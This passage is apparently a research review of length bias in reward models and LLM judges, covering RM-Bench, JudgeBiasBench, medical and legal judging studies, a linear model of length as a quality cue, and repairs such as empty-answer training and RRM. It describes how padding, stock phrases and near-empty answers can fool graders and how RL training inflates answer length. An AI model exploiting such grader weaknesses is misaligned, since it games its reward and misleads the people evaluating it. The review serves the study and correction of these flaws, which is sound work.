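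A later test suggests that even a small model can judge answers without favoring simpler repetition. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, added repeated sentences to the end of good answers and had a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B choose between the padded answer and the original. It chose the padded one in 7.5% of English judgments, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each percentage comes from 40 judgments of only ten answers, so the English and Hindi results differ by just seven judgments.

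These rates are not comparable with the 91.3% for GPT-3.5, because an exact copy is easier to spot than a rephrased one and KC's formula, taken literally, adds only one sentence. Some of the errors may also come from the order of the answers rather than from repetition. Swapping the two answers changed the judge's verdict on 37% of items across all of KC's English tests, which included other kinds of damage to the answers.

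Other recent tests add filler to answers or measure the effect of length in general. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges preferred answers expanded with filler, while a Claude judge preferred the shorter versions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports only a very small verbosity bias in all 21 of its judges. Neither result shows how a current judge would rate the rephrased lists, since a judge that overlooks filler might still detect a repeated point.

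## Length in the scores of reward models and model judges

Researchers have measured how length affects judgments of answers far more thoroughly than how it affects judgments of scenarios. One reason is that developers use scores of answers to train and rank models, so a scorer that overrates long answers distorts both. Answers can also be easier to control. A school mathematics problem has one correct result, and a researcher can triple the length of a solution without changing it. Researchers have no answer key for how bad a broken leg is, so it is harder to show that a longer description of one deserved the same score.

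This difference also limits what one can infer about scenarios. Detail often makes an answer more useful to the user, but a longer description of an event doesn't make the event any better. A model that has learned to reward long answers might therefore rate an injury as better, worse or the same when the description is longer. Results about answers show that length can distort a language model's judgment, but they don't reliably predict the direction or size of any effect on scenarios. The inference is safest for a general model that judges both kinds of text, since a model that loses track of the main point in a long answer may well do the same in a long scenario.

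### Correlation and bias

Length bias is the effect of length on a score when quality stays the same. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, distinguish such biases from judgment errors, in which a judge gets the quality itself wrong. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error, while one that can do the arithmetic but prefers the wrong answer because that answer is longer has a bias.

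A correlation between length and score is not enough to establish a bias. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question about a capital city, giving a 5-word answer 3 and a 30-word answer 2. It then scores two answers to a request for a travel plan, giving a 200-word answer 8 and a 400-word answer 7. Length and score have a correlation of 0.8 across the four answers, yet the model preferred the shorter answer both times. The correlation arises because the travel plans are both longer and higher-scoring than the answers about the capital.

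### Lengthening a correct solution

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied length while holding correctness fixed. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised the average to 477 words.

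Five reward models scored the solutions. A model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in its original and expanded forms. The table gives these rates, followed by two correlations between length and score. The first covers all answers in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and the second is an average over sets of 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

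| Reward model | Original beats incorrect (%) | Expanded beats incorrect (%) | Change (points) | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | -7.5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | -11.8 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | -13.9 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | -25.0 | 0.37 | -0.06 |

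The DeBERTa model, which dates from 2023, gives longer text higher scores. Its accuracy is no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, so the 83.7% it reaches when the correct solution is expanded comes from the added length, not from any skill at mathematics. It would probably have scored the incorrect solution higher about as often if that one had been expanded instead, but the experiment did not test this.

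The other four models are much newer, and Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 ranking when Fein and colleagues ran their tests. All four penalised the longer version. AllenAI-Llama-8B went from choosing the correct solution four times in five to doing little better than chance. A solution with the wrong result should not win because the right one is wordy, even if a mild dislike of padding is defensible.

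The developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far and made the models penalise them. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the models with versions trained on uncurated data. The small Llama model may instead have introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, since the paper describes a correctness check only for the originals. Such mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause, because later removing a length signal from inside the reward models recovered most of the loss for three of the four.

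Length and score are positively correlated for all five models on RewardBench 2, but this doesn't show that all five reward verbosity, since four of them gave the expanded solutions lower scores. The correlation is much smaller among answers to the same prompt, and it is negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Even the same-prompt correlations don't isolate length bias, because the longer answers may be better or worse than the shorter ones.

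Fein and colleagues also scored 64 solutions to each of 807 mathematics problems. DeBERTa's scores rose with length, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the newer models' correlations lay between -0.02 and 0.03. The newer models' scores seem to depend little on ordinary variation in length among solutions, although these models lower a solution's score when it is rewritten to nearly three times its length. The penalty may apply only to extreme lengths, or the laboured style of the rewrites may cause it.

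### RM-Bench

A benchmark can test the same weakness by giving the wrong answer the more attractive style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, received a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

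Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.18 gives the long wrong answer only a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer would choose the wrong one every time. Adding seven words changed the reward about 19 times as much as the factual error did.

The full benchmark has 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown (headings, bold type and similar formatting). For safety prompts, "correct" means helping with a harmless request or refusing a dangerous one. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

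| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer has it in the hard ones. A reward model that can't tell right from wrong and ignores style should score 50% on both. A score clearly below 50% on the hard comparisons means the model favours the elaborate style, at least when it is unsure which answer is correct. Liu and colleagues report that even a leading model of the time scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons.

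The hard score does not isolate length, because two of its three combinations also add Markdown. The detailed answers also contain more information than the concise ones, which are summaries. In the chat section, correct answers average 40 tokens in concise form and 351 in detailed form. Preferring the detailed wrong answer is still a mistake, but either the extra information or the extra length could cause it.

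Two years later, the hard comparisons remain difficult for many reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five in *BIASREDUCER* before trying to repair them. The models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. All five are fairly small and several date from 2024, so they don't represent the best current models. The smallest, a recent Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored highest, so training data may matter more here than size.

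### JudgeBiasBench

RM-Bench tests only reward models. JudgeBiasBench, built by Zhou and colleagues, also covers model judges, and it treats length separately from formatting and ten other features. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash shorten the preferred answer and lengthen the other, preserving their content as far as possible. They kept an edited pair only if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the answer that people had originally preferred, which left 291 of 500 pairs.

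Their measure is a one-way flip rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. The table gives results for ten of the 18 judges. The first seven read both answers together, and the last three are reward models that score each answer separately.

| Judge | Correct before the edit (%) | Correct verdicts lost after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7 | 11.2 |
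| Kimi K2 | 84.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 22.5 |
| o4-mini | 89.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.2 | 12.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 84.2 | 15.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 84.5 | 38.2 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its robustness to length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were almost equally accurate before the edit, but o4-mini then lost nearly three times as large a share of its correct verdicts. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably protect against length bias either. Zhou and colleagues find that reasoning models are less biased overall, but on length o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both did worse than Kimi K2, which answers without extended reasoning.

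These rates include some changes that have nothing to do with length. Any rewording can change the verdict on a close comparison in either direction, and a one-way flip rate counts only the changes from right to wrong. Across all the biases that apply to reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong but also 243 from wrong to right, so much of its apparent sensitivity could be noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is clearly systematic. The filter lowers the rates, because it removes pairs whose new lengths misled Gemini 2.5 Pro and probably leaves those where the difference in quality is easier to see.

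In JudgeBiasBench, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 38.2% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became longer, although it penalised expansion in the mathematics test. The tasks may explain the difference. Extra words add little to a mathematics solution once it reaches the result, but JudgeBiasBench uses general requests, where a fuller answer is often better. Shortening the better answer may also have removed something useful. A reward model doesn't seem to have one length bias that applies to every task, so it would be rash to assume a direction for scenarios.

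### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In JudgeBiasBench, the length edit affected reward models less, on average, than judges that compare two answers. The seven reward models lost about 25% of their correct verdicts, the seven general models prompted to compare answers lost about 32%, and the four judges specially trained for comparison lost 52%. One might expect the opposite, because a judge that reads two answers together can notice that the longer one merely says the same thing in more words, which a reward model cannot do.

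Results vary more within each group than between the two groups, so these averages are weak evidence about the two methods. The closest match is between Qwen3-8B, prompted to compare two answers, and the Skywork reward model built on it. Qwen3-8B lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts, and the reward model lost 12.5%. But the reward model had also trained on a large, carefully filtered set of human preferences, which may explain the whole difference. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would need to test the same trained model both ways, scoring each answer separately in one test and comparing the answers in the other.

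### Longer medical answers

The models in JudgeBiasBench are now old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used several of the leading models of mid-2026 to test whether judges favour their own answers, and also examined the influence of length. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without being told which model wrote which answer. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

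Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in rank (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and 0.59 in rubric score. The shift in rank is substantial, since an answer can move at most seven places. The association was stronger in a second dataset of 200 simulated consultations, where the gain per doubling was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how many turns of the conversation the judges saw.

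Scores and ranks therefore both favoured longer answers. The judges gave scores and ranks in the same reply, with all eight answers in view, so this result does not show that length affects judges as much when they score answers separately as when they compare them.

Ansari and colleagues compared the scores that one judge gave to different answers to the same question. Difficult questions may attract both longer answers and different scores, and some judges are more generous than others, but neither can explain differences within such a group. They also adjusted for the answer's position in the list and for the model that wrote it, so the result can't simply reflect a strong model that always writes at length. In effect, the analysis tests whether a model's answer ranks higher than usual when it is longer than usual compared with the others.

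A longer answer often should score higher, because a model may write more when it has more to say. It could mention a drug interaction that the others missed, or cite the guideline behind its advice. Such additions would deserve higher marks on completeness and verifiability, which the judges were told to reward. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without the five criteria, they agreed with the original rankings on 91.5% of pairs, so they seem to apply much the same standards when nobody lists them. Ansari and colleagues accept that the longer answers' gain may come from added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both. Physicians have not yet finished their own review of the answers, so there is no human ranking to show how much of the gain was deserved.

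### When longer answers say more

Longer answers tend to contain more information, so much of the evidence for length bias could also be explained by judges preferring answers for what they say. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, gives this explanation some support. The researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, ignoring whether it was true. They then measured how much more often a judge agreed with people when people had preferred the more informative answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement was 85.3% in those cases and 26.3% in the others, a gap of 59.0 points. The gap was smaller, at 32.9 points, when they compared cases where people had preferred the longer answer with cases where people had preferred the shorter one.

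When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap for informativeness fell to 44.6 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Most of the preference for informative answers remained, which suggests that some apparent length bias is a preference for information.

But this only partly defends the judges, because the information can be false. In one example, the judge prefers an answer that invents a park's name to the correct answer, which is that the name isn't visible in the photograph. Another, less damaging explanation for the gap is that people preferred the more informative answer in about two thirds of the pairs, so a judge that can't tell which answer is true would do reasonably well by relying on detail.

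In an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others, cited by Ansari and colleagues, some long medical answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions, where their information would be of little use. Information does not easily explain this result, or why two of the three judges in the MT-Bench test usually preferred answers that made every point twice.

The mathematics test is less controlled, because the expanded solutions explain more than the originals. If the newer reward models valued that explanation, they should have preferred the longer solutions, but they preferred the shorter ones. For the medical answers, researchers could separate the effect of added length from that of added information by lengthening one answer without adding clinical information and ranking it again in the same list of eight. Any rise in its rank would be due to the way it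 was written, and the rest of the 1.31 places could be a fair reward for the added information.

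## How training data teach models to reward length

A reward model can learn to favour long answers from its training data in two ways. The raters who compared the answers may have liked length for its own sake, so the model copies their preference. Or the raters may have cared only about quality, but the better answers tended to be longer. A model that judges quality imperfectly can then improve its predictions by treating length as a sign of quality.

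If raters prefer longer answers for their length, their labels are biased, and collecting more labels from the same people repeats the bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) starts from this assumption and presents a training method that treats annotators' labels as containing an added bias towards a named attribute of the text. If length is only a clue to quality, the labels are sound, and the problem is how well the model detects quality in the text.

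### Length as a clue to quality

A small linear model shows how a reward model can learn to reward length from raters who ignore it. Suppose that quality Q and length L each have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.5. The reward model has no direct access to quality. It has only perceived quality, P, which is Q plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. Raters score answers on quality alone, and the reward model predicts their scores as aP + bL. The best weights make the prediction errors uncorrelated with both P and L, which gives two equations:

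$$2a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.5a + b = 0.5$$

The solution is a = 0.43 for perceived quality and b = 0.29 for length, so length gets about two thirds as much weight as perceived quality. Training on comparisons instead of scores would change the scale of the weights but not their ratio.

The weight on length makes sense because perceived quality is partly noise. If two answers look equally good, the longer one is probably a little better than it looks. Using length therefore improves predictions on this data, reducing mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.43. But it causes errors when someone pads an answer. Adding two standard deviations of length raises the answer's predicted quality by 0.57, even if its real quality hasn't changed.

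For a correlation r and a noise variance v, the weights are

$$a = \frac{1 - r^2}{1 - r^2 + v}, \qquad b = \frac{r v}{1 - r^2 + v}$$

With r fixed at 0.5, they change with the noise as follows.

| Noise variance | Weight on perceived quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

A model that judges the quality of a text more accurately therefore relies less on length, even if nobody changes the training data or adds a correction for length. If its estimate of quality had no noise, it would give length no weight, because length would add no information about quality.

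If raters actually prefer longer answers, a model will learn that preference however accurately it reads the answers. If they score answers as Q + 0.2L, the best weight on length rises by exactly 0.2 at every level of noise. The noisy model then gives length a weight of 0.49, and the perfect reader gives it 0.2, the same weight the raters use.

Results from existing reward models only partly support this account. Of the five that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics, only the least accurate favoured longer solutions. But developers had trained the other four to have no length bias, so better reading cannot be the only reason they didn't favour longer solutions. Equally accurate judges in JudgeBiasBench also differed greatly in their sensitivity to length.

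### What people reward when they rate answers

People give longer answers higher ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked to chatbots. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the model, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt.

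The association with length was still positive, at 1.84 points, when people later rated two answers from the same model, so stronger models writing more can't be the only cause.

This is limited evidence of a preference for length itself, because the study is observational and has no independent measure of quality. Some of the 5.56 points may reflect better answers. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, either because the answers were or because length gave that impression. If people use length as a clue to quality, their labels will be biased toward longer answers. A reward model trained on those labels would learn the bias, even though the raters sincerely believed they were judging quality.

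Some of the weight that people give length seems to reflect personal preference. Chen and colleagues searched people's written feedback for requests about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. If length mattered only as a sign of the quality that everyone wants, wanting shorter answers should have made little difference.

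Some people also rewarded length consistently more than others. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives length no weight or prefers shorter answers. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings would apply the average preference for length to these people too.

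Asking raters for their reasons would probably not reveal any of this. The reasons people gave for choosing an answer were closely associated with how well they thought it did on the attribute in question, such as factuality (standardised association 0.55), but hardly at all with its relative length (0.03).

PRISM's creators capped the length of its answers, and the median answer was only 57 words. The search found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of people and requests for shorter ones from only 7%, though it missed most requests of both kinds. These raters may often have been right to want more, and they might well penalise extra words in a thousand-word answer.

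### When the better answer is nearly always longer

If the better answers are almost always longer, even careful raters can't provide labels that separate quality from length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions set the level by asking for more or less depth, completeness, precision and nuance. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between outputs of different levels. The output meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of these comparisons, and the lawyers preferred it in 66.9%.

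A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to prefer the better output or the longer one, and the two rules would lead to different choices on only about 11 pairs. In the linear model, raising the correlation between quality and length from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the weight on perceived quality to 0.09 and raises the weight on length to 0.87.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons. Preference data alone, however much researchers collect, therefore can't show whether a feature such as length matters in itself or only accompanies something that does. Researchers need additional evidence, such as trustworthy labels from another source or an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

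Yang and colleagues kept the excellent output in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 pairs again with the lengths inverted, and the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

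To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Length therefore accounts for 13.3 percentage points, or about 66%, of the excellent outputs' original 20.3-point advantage over chance, leaving 7.0 points for everything else. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

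Yang and colleagues warn that this calculation does not separate length bias from differences in quality. The longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and writing to a word count may change an output in other ways. An "intermediate" memo of 3,000 words could easily cover points that the 1,000-word version left out. A cleaner test would pad the weaker memo with words that have no legal content.

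How much the outputs differed in length seems to have mattered little. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the better output 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 words or more). They may have responded to which output was longer and not to how much longer it was. If so, a linear model describes their choices poorly, because it gives every extra word the same weight.

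The most experienced lawyers chose the longer output least often. Those with at least 20 years in practice preferred the output intended to be better, which was nearly always the longer one, in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The linear model predicts this if senior lawyers read better and need length less as a clue to quality. But they may also just like short memos, and the sample included only seven senior lawyers.

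Results for model judges are just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the intended better output in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. It may recognise legal quality very well, or it may strongly prefer longer memos. The researchers didn't report inverted comparisons for model judges, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### From a slight skew to a strong correlation

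By 2023, researchers had noticed that reward models could follow length much more closely than the labels they learned from. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote the better and worse replies under different instructions. The table shows how often the preferred answer was longer, how often the reward model predicted the label, and how strongly its scores correlated with length across eight answers to the same prompt. The "expected" column is a rough calculation from the first two columns.

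| Dataset | Longer answer preferred (%) | Reward model correct (%) | Expected correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 61.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 70.0 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 80.0 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

It looks odd that a rule that is right only 55.7% of the time should come to dominate the scores, but the linear model predicts much of this. The best predictor leaves out whatever it can't predict, so its scores vary less than the labels do. It still keeps the whole relationship between the labels and length. As a result,

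$$\text{corr}(\text{score}, \text{length}) = \frac{\text{corr}(\text{label}, \text{length})}{\text{corr}(\text{label}, \text{score})}$$

In the worked example, length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality but 0.66 with the predicted scores. This increase is larger when the model is less accurate.

To apply the formula to the three datasets, we can convert each percentage in the table to a correlation. If p is the percentage written as a fraction, the correlation is sin(π(p − 0.5)), which is exact for bell-shaped variables. WebGPT's figures become 0.18 and 0.35, a ratio of about 0.50. The other two datasets give almost the same result. The calculation is approximate because real lengths don't follow a bell curve and Singhal and colleagues measured the correlations on newly generated answers.

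Stack's observed correlation is close to the expected one, while those for WebGPT and RLCD are clearly higher. Singhal and colleagues offer a possible reason. They tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair throughout training, and found that confidence stayed low for most pairs. When confidence was high, the model had usually ranked the longer answer above the shorter one, whether or not people preferred it. A small number of easy pairs in which people preferred the longer answer may therefore influence the model far more than their number suggests.

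The linear model also fails to explain why the correlation stayed at 0.62 for RLCD after the training pairs were balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Under that model, the correlation should have fallen to about zero.

### Length in training by reinforcement

Singhal and colleagues used their WebGPT reward model for reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They compared rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. Improvement at a given length explained 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and longer answers explained the rest.

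Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Model judges then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Dataset | Win rate after training with the reward model (%) | Win rate after training on length alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58 | 56 |
| Stack | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 63 | 64 |

The judges' preference for length may explain some of these wins but can't explain all of them. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), yet the answers chosen this way won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length must have changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for differing too much from the original model discouraged empty repetition, so the model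 reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

These experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and we can infer little about current systems from their exact figures. But they show that a modest imbalance in the comparisons can lead a language model to write more than twice as much.

### Could the same account explain scenario ratings?

All of these experiments concern answers, so extending their findings to scenarios is an inference. It applies most naturally to the ETHICS utility models, which were trained on ranked pairs, as reward models are, and are poor at interpreting text by current standards. The workers who wrote the scenarios may have needed extra words to explain what went wrong in the less pleasant scenario of each pair. If so, a model that interpreted the text imperfectly would learn to give longer scenarios lower scores.

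Researchers could check this by counting how often the longer scenario ranks higher in the training pairs. They could then retrain a model on pairs in which length doesn't predict the ranking and see whether padding still changes its scores.

This account explains ungrammatical repetition less well. People rarely write "a painful painful burn", so the training pairs probably contain too few such cases for a model to learn anything reliable from them. It seems more likely that a model that understands text poorly treats the second "painful" as further evidence of pain, as it would a second injury.

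These experiments apply less directly to general models asked to rate scenarios. Reinforcement may have taught those models to write long answers, but that need not affect how they judge long texts. Lamparth and colleagues studied eight models' replies to r/AmItheAsshole posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer's conduct were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. However, this finding concerns the length of the replies, not the posts, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts had no reliable association with length.

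General models could instead learn from ordinary writing that a long description may mean more is at stake, since people probably write more about serious events than trivial ones. A model that learned this would rate an injury as worse, and a holiday as better, when the description was padded. The linear model also implies that padding should matter most where the substance is hardest to judge. Judgments of ambiguous Reddit dilemmas do flip more often, but this is only weak support because close calls flip easily anyway.

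## Scores for meaningless answers, and training models to reject them

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, and nearly always both answers are sensible. Training adjusts the difference between their scores and doesn't directly set the scores of other kinds of text. Suppose two reward models give the same scores to every training answer, but one gives a string of random letters -5 and the other gives it +5. Both have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer the first, and we can't assume that a reward model will score nonsense low. The ETHICS utility models had the same problem, because all their training scenarios made sense.

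### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured how ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score very short answers, including meaningless ones. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, among them word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

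The highest scores mostly went to reasonable words. One small model scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. But surface features also affected the scores. The second model gave "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would rank the word in capitals above the lower-case version 72% of the time. The code fragment ".life" scored 3.00, also above "love".

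Reward models don't generally give nonsense high scores, though. That second model gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code, while the first gave its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. Both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, which Christian and colleagues attribute to how often those words appear in unsafe or rejected training answers. If that is right, the models have learned to score a harmless sentence lower because its words often appear in such answers.

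Common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is, the effect was clear in two of the ten models when they asked for the "best" thing, in five for the "greatest" and in eight for the "worst". They suggest that it comes from the underlying language models, which learned to predict likely words before any preference training. Balancing the preference data would not necessarily remove it.

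The ten models also disagreed with each other. When they ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, the average Kendall rank correlation between two models was 0.55, so they put a random pair in the same order about 78% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The models agreed less with people, with a correlation of 0.29, or the same order for about 65% of pairs. The people were volunteers on a website who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so the models needn't have matched them closely. Disagreement between the models is harder to justify, since they all answered the same prompt and developers use them for much the same purpose.

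Near-empty answers have also received high scores from model judges, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report.

### Labelling empty answers as failures

The most direct repair is to add the missing examples. Zhao and colleagues worked with judges that compare an answer with a correct reference answer and reply YES or NO. They began with 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label from a larger model. They drew 20,000 of these at random, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the questions, and kept only the first sentence of each. Such a sentence usually announces the task without solving any of it, so they labelled it NO and added it to the training data. The loss for every example is

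$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{correct label})$$

The loss is 2.30 if the judge gives an empty answer a 90% chance of being right, and 0.05 if it gives the answer a 5% chance.

The fairest comparison is with a judge that other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples.

| Measure | Without empty examples (%) | With empty examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
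| Empty answers accepted, average | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Empty answers accepted, worst case | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.00 | 94.45 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.50 | 84.40 |

The training data did not include the empty answers used in the test, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. After this training, accuracy on ordinary answers fell slightly on one benchmark and rose on the other.

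However, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model accepted only 12.6% of the empty answers on average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training on ordinary right and wrong answers, although the untrained model also used a different prompt. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained with the empty examples accepted 0.8%, more than the smaller trained judge, so the training did not work better on the larger model.

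### Pairing prompts with answers to other prompts

A reward model can score well on ordinary pairs without paying much attention to the question, because both answers are already relevant to it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, added pairs in which relevance decides the winner. They combined each prompt and its two answers with four answers from two other prompts, and labelled the pairs by three rules:

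- If both answers were written for the prompt, the original winner wins.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Six answers make 15 pairs, of which one is the original, eight contain one relevant answer, and six are ties. In those eight pairs, former winners and former losers appear equally often on both sides, so a feature that was common among winning answers, such as length or bold type, no longer helps predict which answer wins.

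The reward model reads both answers and gives the probability that the first is better. Its target y is 1 if the first should win, 0 if the second should, and 0.5 for a tie. With p as the predicted probability, the standard loss for such targets is

$$\text{loss} = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Liu and colleagues had 700,000 original pairs and could have added 14 times as many new ones. They kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

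On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that irrelevant features matter less in reasoning questions. The added pairs may also have trained the model to give relevance too much weight, since a wrong solution to a problem is just as relevant as a right one.

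To test the models on altered inputs, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 10% of the winning training answers. When they added the phrase to some new answers, the repaired model picked those answers less often than the ordinary model did. A chatbot trained with the repaired model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), from another group, also reports that pairing prompts with random answers is effective.

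Still, the labels don't rule out a preference for length. A model could learn to choose the relevant answer if there is only one, call a tie if there is none, and choose the longer answer if both are relevant. That rule would fit every added pair and still benefit from any length imbalance in the original pairs. The experiments suggest that training moved the model away from such a rule, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

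### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

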